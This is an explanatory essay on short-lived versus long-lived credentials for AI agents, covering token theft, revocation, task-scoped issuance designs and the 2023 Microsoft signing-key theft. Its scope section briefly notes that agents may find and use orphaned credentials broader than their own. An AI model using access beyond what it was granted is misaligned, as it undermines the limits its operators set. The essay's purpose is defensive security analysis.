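# Short-lived task keys and long-lived signing keys for autonomous agents: exposure after theft, rotation and revocation

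## What a key proves and how long a stolen one stays useful

An autonomous agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by calling other services, for example to read a mailbox, edit a code repository or book a payment. To use each service, the agent presents a credential, which is anything that proves its identity or its permission. Some credentials last for years, until somebody withdraws them. Others are ephemeral, made when needed and valid for only minutes or hours. The difference matters most after a theft. A copied long-lived key works until its owner notices and acts, while a copied ephemeral key soon expires by itself.

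Companies and standards bodies have argued for decades about how long keys should last, and agents have reopened the argument. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked industry about its uses of agents and its concerns about them. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, one question was whether an agent's identity should be ephemeral and specific to a task, or fixed. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo drew on the replies for a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*, which says many organisations deploy short-lived agents without realising that "agentic credentials and authorizations need to reflect that ephemerality". On this view, an agent that exists for ten minutes should not carry a key that works for a year.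 Fisher and Galluzzo don't estimate how much a shorter key life would help, which depends on what the thief takes and how quickly the owner finds out.

### Key pairs, signatures, certificates and tokens

Software generates a key pair as two linked numbers. The owner keeps one private, the signing key, and may give the other, the public key, to anyone. The signing key turns a message into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. Nobody can feasibly work out the signing key from the public key.

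An agent can authenticate to a service by signing a fresh random value from that service. A correct signature shows that whoever replied could use the signing key at that moment. It does not show that the reply came from the agent, because a thief with a copy of the key would pass the same check.

A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner. An issuer, the service that certifies keys or hands out tokens, identifies the owner by signing a certificate, a short document that links the key to its owner and gives the dates between which the link is valid. A verifier, the service that checks a credential before it acts, needs only the issuer's public key in advance to check certificates for thousands of agents it has never met.

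Tokens are simpler to use and easier to steal. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a key. (OAuth is a common protocol that lets users and companies give software access to their data without handing over a password.) An access token, the kind an agent presents to a service, is often a bearer token signed by the issuer. It contains the issuer's name, the agent's identifier, the intended recipient, and the times of issue and expiry. A static API key, the string that many services give to developers, works like a bearer token but usually has no expiry and gives access to everything the service offers. NIST objects that neither proves identity and that people leave both unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs.

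### What the thief has taken

A thief who steals an access token can do whatever it permits, at the services that accept it, until it expires. The thief cannot make a new token or extend the stolen one, because changing its dates invalidates the issuer's signature. Jones and Hardt (2012) advised lifetimes of an hour or less. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for federal agencies and their cloud providers, recommended the same limit.

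The one-hour figure can understate how long stolen credentials stay useful, because many systems pair the access token with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one runs out. A thief who also copies the refresh token can keep making that exchange until the refresh token expires. For people, Galluzzo and Regenscheid tie the refresh token's lifetime to how often the person must log in again. For non-human use, where nobody logs in, they ask instead for added controls such as registered devices and monitoring for misuse.

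The agent's own signing key is more valuable than any one token because its holder can sign as the agent. If the issuer gives tokens to whoever proves possession of that key, a thief can also keep collecting genuine new ones, and a short token lifetime does nothing to stop this. The key may also remain valid after its certificate expires. Barker and Barker (2025) note in *Recommendation for Key Management* that an issuer may certify the same public key again with new dates, in which case the signing key's life can run to the end of the last certificate. An agent that renews its certificate every day but keeps the same key pair therefore has a long-lived key.

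The issuer's signing key makes all the other keys valid. A thief who holds it can sign a token for any agent, with any permission, without stealing anything from the agents themselves. Expiry dates on tokens give no protection because the thief chooses them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe the result as virtually unfettered access to the connected systems. Galluzzo also told Fierce Network, in *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, that such a theft makes attacks much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate. Barker and Barker add that if the issuer is a certificate authority, the thief can also forge certificates and the lists of revoked certificates.

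A stolen issuer's key stays useful until verifiers stop trusting the matching public key. If the key belongs to the root authority at the top of a certificate system, every user of the system has to install a new public key. This is why the two NIST drafts treat issuers' keys so differently from tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid would let a cloud provider use one token-signing key for at most 30 days if many customers share it, three months if each customer has its own, and a year if an organisation runs the system on its own premises. For federal systems rated at moderate risk or above, they also require hardware that stores the key and signs with it. The Microsoft key stolen in 2023 was an issuer's key.

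### Expiry, rotation, revocation, proof of possession

A verifier checks a credential's expiry date against its clock and rejects the credential after that date, without needing a message. The credential's time to live (TTL), the period from issue to expiry, therefore limits how long a thief can use it, even if the owner never learns of the theft.

Revocation requires a message that reaches every verifier. Some systems keep a central record of valid sessions, which each service checks on every request. Revocation then takes effect almost at once, but everything depends on a central server. In most large systems, the verifier instead checks only the signature and the dates, without contacting the issuer. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that in such systems immediate and global revocation "is not always possible" before the token expires. They propose combining short-lived access tokens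 with refresh tokens. To revoke access, the issuer refuses the next exchange, and any access tokens still in circulation expire within the hour.

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and withdraws the old one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that verifiers accept both for a while so that nothing breaks during the changeover. A stolen copy of the old key keeps working during that overlap. Barker and Barker say that replacing keys after a short period generally improves security. But they warn that when people distribute keys by hand, changing them more often may raise the risk of exposure, and a few well-controlled changes can be more prudent. As a rough order-of-magnitude guideline, they suggest using a private signature key for one to three years. They chose that range mainly because someone is more likely to get at a key in two years than in one, and less because of the risk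 of code-breaking.

With proof of possession, the agent holds a key pair, the issuer ties the token to it, and the verifier requires a signature from the private key along with the token. Someone who finds only the token in a log file can't use it. NIST names one such scheme, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, as a way to mitigate many token thefts. The scheme makes a bearer token more like a certificate, so a thief has to target the private key instead.

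### The exposure window

How long does a stolen credential stay useful? Call the remaining lifetime at the moment of theft r. Call the detection delay D, the time from the theft to its discovery, and the revocation delay R, the time from the decision to revoke until every verifier refuses the credential. (Any time spent hesitating between discovery and decision counts here as part of R.) A key that a thief copies once works for

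min(r, D + R)

that is, until it expires or until the defenders kill it, whichever comes sooner. The formula and the numbers below are plain arithmetic on these definitions, with assumed delays. They are not measurements.

Suppose the owner of a key notices the theft after eight days (D) and needs two more to get the key refused everywhere (R), so D + R is 10 days. The thief can use the key for 10 days if it had 60 days left when it was stolen, but for only 12 minutes if it had 12 minutes left.

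Thieves usually don't know or choose how much life a key has left, so this calculation assumes that the theft happens at a random moment in the key's life. A 90-day key has more than 10 days left in 80 cases out of 90, and the window is then the full 10 days. In the other 10 cases the key expires first, after five days on average. The mean window is therefore 10 × 80/90 + 5 × 10/90, or about 9.4 days. In general, the mean window is (D + R) − (D + R)²/(2L) for a lifetime L longer than D + R, and L/2 for a shorter one.

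| Key lifetime | Longest window | Mean window |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1 year | 10 days | 9.9 days |
| 90 days | 10 days | 9.4 days |
| 30 days | 10 days | 8.3 days |
| 10 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Moving from keys without expiry to 90-day keys takes real work, but it shortens the average time a stolen key stays useful by only about 6 per cent. Halving the lifetime to 45 days brings that average to 8.9 days. If the company instead kept its 90-day keys and halved its response time from ten days to five, the average would fall to about 4.9 days. When keys last much longer than the company takes to respond, almost all the gain comes from responding faster. When keys expire before the company can respond, the gain comes from shortening their lifetime instead. A stolen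 15-minute key stays useful for the same time whether the company needs ten days to respond or a hundred.

A 90-day expiry limits how long a thief can use a key after an undetected theft, and Barker and Barker call undetected compromise the worst form of key compromise. If nobody detects the theft, the key works for its remaining lifetime, r. That averages 45 days for a 90-day key and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute key, while a key without expiry works indefinitely.

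The table assumes that a key is stolen at a random moment in its life, but the time it has left can be longer or shorter than this implies. Malicious code that runs whenever an agent starts will catch every key when it is new, so the thief gets the full 15 minutes. A thief who reads yesterday's log file will find that all the 15-minute tokens have expired, while a 90-day key in the same file is very probably still valid (89 chances in 90, if it entered the log at a random point in its life). Because keys often turn up in logs and configuration files, the second case may well be more common, and the table would then understate the advantage of short lifetimes.

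Measuring exposure in minutes can also make a short-lived key look safer than it is. In seven and a half minutes, a script making ten requests a second sends 4,500 of them. Some formal models of revocation count the thief's operations instead of the minutes.

### A thief who stays

The formula assumes that a thief copies a key only once. An intruder who stays inside the agent's runtime, the machine or container that runs the agent, can read each new key as it arrives. The window is then the length of the stay plus the time left on the last key.

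If an intruder stays for three days and the agent gets a new key every 15 minutes, the intruder can copy 288 keys in turn. The last one expires on average 7.5 minutes after the defenders remove the intruder, for an average total exposure of three days and 7.5 minutes. Short lifetimes reduce only the exposure after removal. With a 90-day key, the intruder would leave with a copy that worked for another 45 days on average, unless the defenders revoked it. Removing the intruder is therefore nearly enough when keys are short-lived, but defenders must also find and revoke every long-lived credential the intruder could reach.

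Proof of possession helps less against an intruder on the machine than against a leaked log, because an intruder who can read the token can often read the private key stored beside it. If the key is in hardware that does not allow it to be exported, the intruder can use the hardware to sign while they have access but cannot copy the key.

Revocation can fail while the intruder is still in the runtime, because after the defenders withdraw the old key, the intruder can copy the new one the issuer supplies. D and R start to count only once the runtime is clean.

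### Scope

A stolen credential is limited by its lifetime and its scope, which is the set of resources and actions it gives access to. Limiting one doesn't remove the need to limit the other. Losing a 15-minute token that can delete every repository a company owns is worse than losing a 90-day key that can only read one calendar. A task-scoped credential limits both, because it covers only the resources and actions of one task and should expire when that task ends.

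The standards treat scope as a separate requirement. Jones and Hardt recommend that issuers name the intended recipients in each token, so that a token stolen at one service can't be used at another. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require this and say issuers should limit each token's permissions to the minimum needed for the job. They also say an issuer's signing key should be valid for only the smallest reasonable group of customers, so that the theft of one group's key does not expose the others.

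NIST warns that moving off static API keys does not by itself narrow access, because companies carry their broad, role-based permissions over into the new systems. Agents make the problem worse because they try many routes to a goal, and even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find and use an orphaned credential that somebody left behind. If the agent can read a file containing a broader key, the narrow scope of its own token no longer limits what it, or an intruder in its runtime, can do.

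## Credentials issued for one agent task

A company may start a new agent for every click, message or timer. Each agent runs for a few minutes, and the next one uses the same credential. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, of which 53 per cent relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* (Artis, 2026) proposes instead that each run of an agent have its own identity and a token for its one task, and that both end when the task does.

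The proposal is a security pattern that anyone can build in their own way. Its reference implementation is an issuer called AgentWrit, whose documentation is detailed enough to follow one credential from start to finish.

### From launch to release

Before any agent runs, an operator registers the application that will start the agents and sets its scope ceiling, the widest access it may grant. The issuer gives the application a client ID and a client secret, which it uses each time it starts an agent.

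The application obtains a launch token for each new agent. According to AgentWrit's *Concepts*, a launch token works once, expires after 30 seconds by default and sets the widest scope the agent may request. The agent's software then creates a key pair, which stays in memory, and asks the issuer for a nonce, a random number that the issuer accepts only once and within 30 seconds. The agent signs the nonce and sends back the signature with its public key, the launch token, the name of its task and the scope it wants.

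The issuer checks that the requested scope fits within the launch token's scope and that the signature matches the public key. It marks the nonce and the launch token as used so that someone who recorded the exchange can't replay it. The agent receives an identity and a token that lasts five minutes by default. The identity is a string that names the orchestrator (the program that started the agent), the task and this instance of the agent, and the issuer never reuses it.

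A scope in AgentWrit consists of an action, a kind of resource and an identifier. An agent that analyses one customer's account might hold only read:customers:12345. The identifier can be a wildcard, so a token for read:customers:* gives access to every customer, though it is just as short-lived. AgentWrit enforces the scope the application requests but cannot check whether it matches what the task needs.

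Whenever the agent presents its token, the verifier checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date, whether the token has been revoked, and whether its scope covers the request. If the task runs long, the agent requests a new token before the old one expires. The new token has the same identity and scope but new dates, and the issuer revokes the old one. Artis also requires a limit on the number of renewals. An agent can pass some or all of its scope to another agent in a token that lasts 60 seconds by default, and that agent can pass it on in turn, up to five times. The scope cannot grow at any step.

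When the task is finished, the application can release the token, and the issuer rejects it after that. Release is optional, and AgentWrit recommends it mainly because it makes the audit log clearer. A service that checks tokens without contacting the issuer will accept a released token until it expires. For agents that crash before releasing their tokens, Artis describes a heartbeat, a regular signal from the agent. If the signal stops, the issuer revokes the agent's credentials. Artis's list of what works in AgentWrit today does not include the heartbeat.

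A task credential stops working when the task ends if someone releases it and verifiers check with the issuer. Otherwise, it expires within five minutes of its last renewal.

Choosing the scope is harder than enforcing it. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, objects to ordinary credentials because nobody can predict what an agent built on a language model will do, so nobody can set its permissions in advance. Issuing credentials for each task moves the choice of permissions from deployment to the start of the task, but someone still has to decide what the agent will need before it does any work. In AgentWrit's demonstration, a medical assistant, a language model reads the request and picks its tools, and the application then creates agents with the scopes those tools need for one patient. Requests from the model for another patient's records are refused. The approach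 suits work that divides neatly by patient or customer. A task such as finding out why a website is slow has no such boundary, and I expect applications to use the wildcard there.

### What a stolen task token is good for

Artis says that a thief gains nothing by copying the token, because it works only with a private key that the agent holds. AgentWrit's documentation describes weaker protection. Its Python library calls the token "a standard Bearer JWT" (JWT is a common token format), and none of the four checks requires a signature from the agent's key. The agent proves that it holds the key once, when it registers, and after that the token alone is enough for any service that runs only those checks. AgentWrit also supports connections in which both ends present certificates, and a verifier could use these to tie a token to its holder, as the pattern requires.

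Renewal could also help a thief. AgentWrit does not mention requiring a fresh signature at renewal. If the token alone is enough, a thief who copies it can renew it and keep access beyond five minutes, up to the renewal limit. The owner could notice the theft, because renewal revokes the old token and the real agent's next request would fail.

An application's client secret is more useful to a thief than an agent's task token. AgentWrit's documentation uses as a case study a flaw made public in December 2025 in LangChain, a popular library for building agents. It let an attacker read the environment variables of the program running the agent, where developers often put keys. An agent that held only a five-minute token would have exposed little. But the AgentWrit library needs its client secret in the environment variables of the process that creates the agents, and in the library's introductory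 example the agent runs in that same process. There, the LangChain flaw would expose a credential that can launch new agents, up to the application's scope ceiling, until the operator changes it.

Developers can avoid this by running the agents in a separate process that never sees the secret. The pattern also lets the machine or cloud platform confirm the identity of a new agent, so that step needs no shared secret. Neither measure stops an intruder inside the agent's runtime from taking the token while it is still valid, as happened to the software project TanStack in 2026.

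### A key that the user certifies

Docs.rs' *Module agent_key* documents a smaller design, with no central issuer, in a library for the Rust programming language. Each user has a key. When an agent starts, the software makes a key pair for it and keeps the pair only in memory, and the user's key signs a certificate that vouches for the agent and describes it. Another program checks this certificate once, remembers the agent's public key, and then needs only that key to verify the agent's signatures. An agent can certify other agents, each with narrower rights than its own.

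Nothing in this design has to stay online for agents to work. The agent signs with its key instead of presenting a token, so a leaked log contains signatures but no reusable credential. A thief with one user's key can impersonate only that user's agents, whereas a thief with AgentWrit's signing key can impersonate everyone's. However, a user's key is probably stored on a laptop, with less protection than a company would give a central server.

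An agent's key kept in memory disappears when the agent stops, but a thief who has copied it keeps access until the key expires or is revoked. The documentation describes the key as short-lived but does not give its lifetime. A program that checks the certificate only at first contact must also store its expiry time, or it will keep trusting the key after the certificate expires. However, people may want to check signatures long after the key is gone, which is the problem that the signing service Sigstore addresses.

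### The 21,667 hours

Artis's headline argument for the pattern is a number. Suppose that 100 agents run at once, that each finishes its task in two minutes while holding a 15-minute token, and that this happens 1,000 times a day. Each token then stays valid for 13 minutes after the work is done:

100 agents × 1,000 cycles × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes, or about 21,667 hours a day

Artis rounds this down to 21,666 and describes it as time in which a stolen credential remains valid for finished work.

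The multiplication is right, but the workload doesn't fit into a day. A thousand two-minute cycles take 2,000 minutes and a day has 1,440, so 100 agents working nonstop could complete only 720 cycles each, which brings the total to 15,600 hours. Completing 100,000 tasks a day would take about 139 concurrent agents. The pattern's web page gives the load as 1,000 invocations a day with 100 concurrent agents. If those 1,000 are the whole day's work, the total is 217 hours.

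These are corrections to an example, and a larger company would easily reach the original figure. The more serious problem is that hours of validity don't measure theft. The total adds up the minutes that 100,000 tokens stay valid after their tasks end, but nearly all of those tokens will never be stolen. It also gives absurd rankings. If all the agents shared one API key that never expired, the total would be zero, because some agent would always be working. The table uses the same 100,000 two-minute tasks, and its 60-minute row uses the token lifetime from the same comparison in Artis's *Stop Credentialing Your AI Agents Like It's 2019*.

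| Credential | Valid after the work, per day | Longest use of a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| One shared API key, no expiry | 0 hours | Until someone revokes it |
| 60-minute tokens | 96,667 hours | 60 minutes |
| 15-minute tokens | 21,667 hours | 15 minutes |
| 5-minute tokens, never released | 5,000 hours | 5 minutes |
| 5-minute tokens, released after the task | 0 hours | 2 minutes |

The first and last rows have the same score, though the first is the arrangement the pattern is meant to replace and the last is the pattern at its best. The last row's score also depends on verifiers checking with the issuer and on nobody renewing the stolen token.

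The spare hours can be used to estimate how many live tokens there are to steal. Spread over the 1,440 minutes of a day, 1,300,000 spare minutes mean that about 900 finished agents have a valid token at any moment. That matters if a thief gets into a place where all the tokens collect, such as a log server. With 15-minute tokens, a thief who copied everything there would get about 1,040 live tokens, including those still in use, with an average of 7.5 minutes left on each. With five-minute tokens, the thief would get about 350, with an average of 2.5 minutes left, so the total stolen token time would be a ninth as long. A thief who copies one token at a random moment gets an average of 2.5 minutes instead of 7.5. Shorter tokens reduce exposure in both cases, but by much less than the fall from 21,667 hours to "near zero" that Artis describes.

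### What issuance costs

Issuing 100,000 tokens a day means issuing about 1.2 a second. AgentWrit needs three requests per token (for the launch token, the nonce and the token itself), or about 3.5 requests a second, which an ordinary server can handle.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, timed issuance in a related design for agents that manage cloud systems. There the agent only proposes a change, such as opening a port in a firewall. A separate service checks that the proposal has approval, obtains a credential for that one change and carries it out. He and Yu ran each test 5,000 times, one request at a time. Getting a temporary session from Amazon's cloud, AWS, took a median of 46.7 milliseconds, and one request in a hundred took longer than 158.4. Getting a token from Kubernetes, a common system for running software in containers, took a median of 12.1 milliseconds, with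 18.3 at the same slow end. (One sentence in the paper puts the AWS figure at 105.2 milliseconds, which matches neither of its own measurements.)

A delay of 47 milliseconds adds 0.04 per cent to a two-minute task. Delay matters more when every action gets its own credential, as in He and Yu's design. Their service added a median of 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change on AWS that would otherwise take about 85 milliseconds. About a third of that came from issuing the credential, and most of the rest came from checking that the firewall had not changed since the approval. The measurements come from He and Yu's own prototype in one AWS region, so they are better as a rough guide to scale than as a forecast for other systems.

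Throughput could become a limit sooner than delay. He and Yu's prototype peaked at 240 AWS sessions a second, about 200 times the load in Artis's example, and AWS rejected requests above that rate. But agents don't start evenly through the day. If one event launched 1,000 of them together, the last would wait about four seconds. If every agent needed a fresh credential for each of 200 actions, the average load would be about equal to the prototype's peak.

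The bigger drawback is that agents can't work unless the issuer is running. He and Yu call their service a single point of failure, because an outage blocks every change that any agent tries to make. They recommend copies in several data centres and a standby database, which add a good deal of infrastructure. In AgentWrit, an outage would immediately stop new agents from starting. Running agents would stop within five minutes, when their tokens expired, or immediately at services that check each token with the issuer. With 15-minute tokens, more of them would keep working through a short outage. Running a second copy of the issuer isn't a simple fix, because the two copies could disagree about information that the issuer keeps in memory. AgentWrit's *Changelog* calls this a "split-brain" risk.

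### Tokens and tasks of different lengths

An issuer has to choose a token's lifetime before anyone knows how long the task will take. If the token expires before the task ends, the agent has to renew it. A three-hour task would need at least 36 five-minute tokens in a row, and a failed renewal could stop the agent halfway through a change, as could revocation mid-task. AgentWrit advises against the pattern for agents that run for hours or days and suggests rotating their credentials instead. GitGuardian's *Short-Lived Credentials in Agentic Systems* accepts lifetimes of one to six hours for some stages of long-running work. It treats the exact number of hours as less important than splitting the work so that each stage has its own narrow credential.

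On long tasks, frequent renewal lets the issuer end an agent's access within minutes by refusing the next renewal. An owner who issues one six-hour token for reliability gives up that ability.

A token that lasts too long outlives its task, which is the case Artis worries about. Sometimes the owner can't prevent this, because an agent often needs credentials from platforms that set their own minimum lifetimes. AWS will not issue a session shorter than 900 seconds (15 minutes). *Credential Lifecycle Management for AI Agents* gives the maximum as 12 hours and the default as one hour. The design by He and Yu requests 60-second tokens from Kubernetes but has to use the 15-minute minimum on AWS, which is also the lifetime of the tokens in Artis's example. An agent that follows the pattern and then exchanges its five-minute token for an AWS session still finishes a two-minute task with 13 minutes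 left on the session.

He and Yu limit what an AWS session can do in the time left after its task ends. Each session permits one kind of action, on one resource where AWS can enforce that, and their own service checks details that AWS cannot, such as the port number. That service also keeps the session's credentials from the agent, so an intruder in the agent's runtime cannot copy them.

### The key that stays

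The issuer signs every token in the pattern, so its signing key has to outlast them all. AgentWrit keeps the same signing key when it restarts. Its documentation said otherwise until April 2026, when a correction explained that tokens survive a restart because the key does.

A thief who copies an issuer's signing key can forge tokens at will. Revocation would do little, because AgentWrit checks lists of revoked tokens, agents, tasks and delegation chains, and a forged token would appear on none of them. Artis counts the theft of a credential store among the pattern's 17 critical risks and says that a full breach would yield only tokens that expire within minutes, which is true if the store holds only tokens. AgentWrit states that all guarantees fail if the issuer is compromised.

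Some issuers also hold static API keys, because many services still accept nothing else. IETF's *Credential Broker for Agents* (2026), a draft specification, has the issuer keep the real credentials and give agents short-lived substitutes. agentgateway (2026), which promotes a proxy that adds the real token to each request after it leaves the agent, quotes the draft's description of the issuer as "the highest-value target in the architecture". This design leaves no long-lived secrets with the agents to be stolen, but it concentrates those secrets in the issuer.

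Owners can protect the issuer that holds the signing key better than they could protect thousands of agents. Ephyr, an open-source issuer for agents, keeps its signing key in a separate process that has no network access and only signs. An intruder who takes over the rest of Ephyr could presumably still request signatures from that process, but could not steal the key.

Short-lived tokens also make the issuer's key easier to replace. After switching to a new key, the operator has to accept the old one only until the last token signed with it expires, which takes 15 minutes for 15-minute tokens and a year for one-year tokens. An operator could therefore replace the signing key every day, whereas NIST's draft allows 30 days for a key shared by many customers. A thief who copied the key once without being noticed could then use it for about a day. Verifiers would have to fetch each new public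 key automatically from a trusted source, which itself depends on some longer-lived key.

### Designs that keep a longer-lived key

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is designed to stop thieves from taking an agent's private key, which makes the key's lifetime less important. It is modeled on the passkey, the key pair that lets a person log in to a website without a password. A separate program on the agent's machine makes one key pair for each agent and service, inside secure hardware that signs with the private key but never reveals it. On a laptop the key may last as long as a person permits, while in the cloud it lasts for one task. The person gives permission by signing a list of allowed services and actions with an expiry date, and can require fresh approval each time for some actions. When a service receives the agent's signature, it returns a short-lived access token that works only together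 with the agent's key.

Malware on the same machine can't copy the key, but it can try to use it by asking the authenticator for a signature. The authenticator refuses requests from any program it didn't launch. Ganesan acknowledges that this check is only software, that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request, and that an intruder with administrator rights can defeat it. For the riskiest actions, the remaining defence is the person's approval, perhaps on a phone. Nobody has yet tested how carefully people would read a stream of approval requests.

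An intruder who spends three days in an agent's runtime can leave with a short-lived token that works for a few more minutes. If the key were in hardware, the intruder would leave with nothing usable, even if the key were valid for another year. Neither design prevents misuse within the agent's scope while the intruder has access. Hardware also protects against malware that harvests files. In the Nx attack of 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan expects that the hardware design would have blocked this because there would have been no credentials on disk, but that is a judgement from reading about the incident. Nobody has built the full system, so there are no measurements to compare with He and Yu's. Services would also have to add support for checking a new kind of signature.

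Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, keep the agent's identity for a different reason. They want agents from different organisations to be able to find out who built an unfamiliar agent, what code it runs and who operates it. Their Agent Identity Card is a persistent credential that ties the agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs, with a separate signature for each. For each interaction, the agent uses session tokens with the least privilege it needs, and permissions can only narrow as they pass from developer to operator to running agent.

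A stranger can learn little about an agent from an identity that AgentWrit retires after two minutes. The identity shows that the agent had a valid launch token and which orchestrator and task it belongs to. AgentWrit plans to add proof of the agent's model and code. Within one company this may not matter, because the orchestrator's name is enough to trace an action. Between companies, a lasting identity lets others check an agent and hold it responsible. But the agent signs its record of actions with a private key tied to that identity, which gives a thief something lasting to steal. InterSAGE relies on the operating system's kernel to protect that key. Zou and colleagues present a framework and leave performance tests and detailed proofs to later papers.

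The same choice has higher stakes for blockchain wallets, because whoever holds a wallet's key controls its money, and usually nobody can reverse a payment or reset the key. An agent that trades should therefore never have the wallet key. Nexus' *Agent Keys* describes the usual alternative for a trading service. The agent gets its own key pair, which the wallet's owner registers once with a signature from the wallet key. The agent can then trade with its own key, and the wallet key can stay offline. Developers often call such a delegated key a session key. AGW CLI's *Security and Session Model* describes a similar method for a wallet that agents operate from the command line. The software makes a key on the user's machine, the user approves it in a browser together with a policy, and the wallet checks later requests against that policy.

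In both cases the main protection is that the agent's key can do less than the wallet's. A short life would add a second limit, but an agent can lose a lot of money in five minutes of trading, so a cap on amounts or on permitted trades would probably matter more than the expiry.

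## Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used forged access tokens to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. It forged the tokens with a copy of a signing key that Microsoft had made in 2016. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and believes it is based in China and was spying. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and security executives, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

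The key belonged to the issuer for Microsoft's consumer accounts, such as those used for Outlook.com. Organisations log in through a separate issuer, now called Entra ID, which has its own keys. The certificate dates below come from *Compromised Microsoft Key* by the cloud security company Wiz, which traced the key through archived copies of Microsoft's public key lists.

| Date | Event | Age of the key |
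|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2016 | Microsoft issues the key's certificate | New |
| March 2021 | Planned retirement | 4 years 11 months |
| 4 April 2021 | The certificate expires | 5 years |
| April to August 2021 | Storm-0558 has access to Microsoft's corporate network | 5 years |
| 15 May 2023 | First known use of forged tokens | 7 years 1 month |
| 15–16 June 2023 | The State Department notices and tells Microsoft | 7 years 2 months |
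| 27 June 2023 | Microsoft's webmail for organisations rejects the key | 7 years 2 months |
| 3 July 2023 | Microsoft blocks the key for affected consumer accounts | 7 years 3 months |

The Board reports that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but Microsoft (2023) describes a staged shutdown from 26 June to 3 July. The later dates fit the other evidence better. According to the Board's own chronology, Microsoft did not discover which key had signed the tokens until 26 June, and Wiz found the public key still on Microsoft's trusted list on 27 June.

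### What one issuer key could do

In 2021 the same group had captured a Microsoft engineer's login token and replayed it to enter the company's corporate network. That token gave the group one employee's access, whereas Microsoft's signing key, according to the Board, opened essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, the company's email service for organisations.

A thief can forge a token without contacting the victim. According to Wiz, the thief writes a token containing the victim's email address, names Microsoft as the issuer and signs it with the stolen key. The service that receives the token downloads Microsoft's list of trusted public keys, checks the signature against the matching key and finds it valid. Because the thief signs the token on their own computer, Microsoft has no record of issuing it.

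Besides the 22 organisations, Storm-0558 got into 503 related personal accounts. If tokens last an hour, uninterrupted access to those accounts from 15 May to 3 July would take about 590,000 stolen tokens (503 accounts × 49 days × 24 hours). The group did not need uninterrupted access, and stealing refresh tokens would reduce the number, but each stolen token would still open only one account. With the issuer's key, the group could sign a token for a new target at any time.

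Wiz argued that the key could have given access to much more than email, including SharePoint, Teams and any outside application that lets people log in with a personal Microsoft account. Microsoft saw forged tokens only in its two mail services, which doesn't contradict Wiz's claim about what the key made possible. Most of the outside applications kept too few logs for anyone to check whether attackers had used forged tokens on them.

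Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a consumer key could open organisations' mailboxes, which it should not have been able to do. In September 2018 the company began publishing the public keys of its consumer and enterprise issuers in one combined list, and told developers to check that each token came from the right issuer for its account. The software library it gave them checked only the signature. When the mail teams adopted the combined list in 2022, they assumed that the library also checked the issuer.

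The key therefore became able to open organisations' mailboxes in 2022, a year after Microsoft had planned to retire it. If Storm-0558 stole it in 2021, the key became much more valuable after the theft. The exposure window measures only time, so it does not reflect this increase. Over seven years, other people keep changing the software that accepts a key, and some of their mistakes may extend what the key can do.

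### An expiry date that verifiers ignored

To retire a signing key, the issuer has to stop signing with it and verifiers have to stop accepting its signatures. Microsoft called the stolen key "inactive", which seems to mean that its own systems no longer signed tokens with it. A thief with a copy could still sign tokens that verifiers would accept, because the key's public half was still on the trusted list.

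The certificate had expired 771 days before the known forgeries began, but that did not stop them either. Each entry in the list that Wiz examined contains the public key, an identifier and a copy of the certificate, which includes its validity dates. A verifier that takes the key directly from the entry never reads those dates. Verifiers did check each token's expiry date, but the thief had set it.

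Microsoft could have made the key useless in 2021 by deleting one entry from the list. If its systems had stopped signing with the key, the deletion would have affected few genuine users, and only until their last tokens expired. Some services might still have accepted the key for a while, because many applications keep their own copy of the list. Wiz warned in 2023 that any application still using an old copy remained open to forged tokens, and noted that Microsoft advises refreshing the copy at least once a day.

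### How an outage made the key older

The Board gives two reasons why the key was not retired as planned. First, Microsoft ran into unforeseen difficulties while hardening the consumer key systems, which delayed the key's removal. Second, it had stopped rotating consumer keys entirely after a major cloud outage in 2021 that it linked to its manual rotation process. The consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff had replaced its keys by hand at long intervals. The newer system for organisations already rotated its keys automatically. Microsoft meant to do the same for consumer keys but had not done so before the intrusion.

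The Board does not describe the fault behind the outage, but rotating an issuer's key can easily cause one. Every verifier needs the new public key before the issuer starts signing with the matching private key, and must not drop the old public key too soon. If staff get either step wrong, legitimate users can't log in.

If one manual rotation in 50 caused an outage, a company that rotated its key once a year would have an outage every 50 years on average, and one that rotated monthly would have one about every four years. The error rate is invented, but whatever the real rate is, rotating monthly instead of yearly gives twelve times as many chances of an outage. People who have just dealt with an outage have a strong reason to rotate less often. They have no such reason to rotate more often, because an ageing key causes no trouble until somebody misuses it, and Microsoft had no alert to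 tell its staff how old the keys were.

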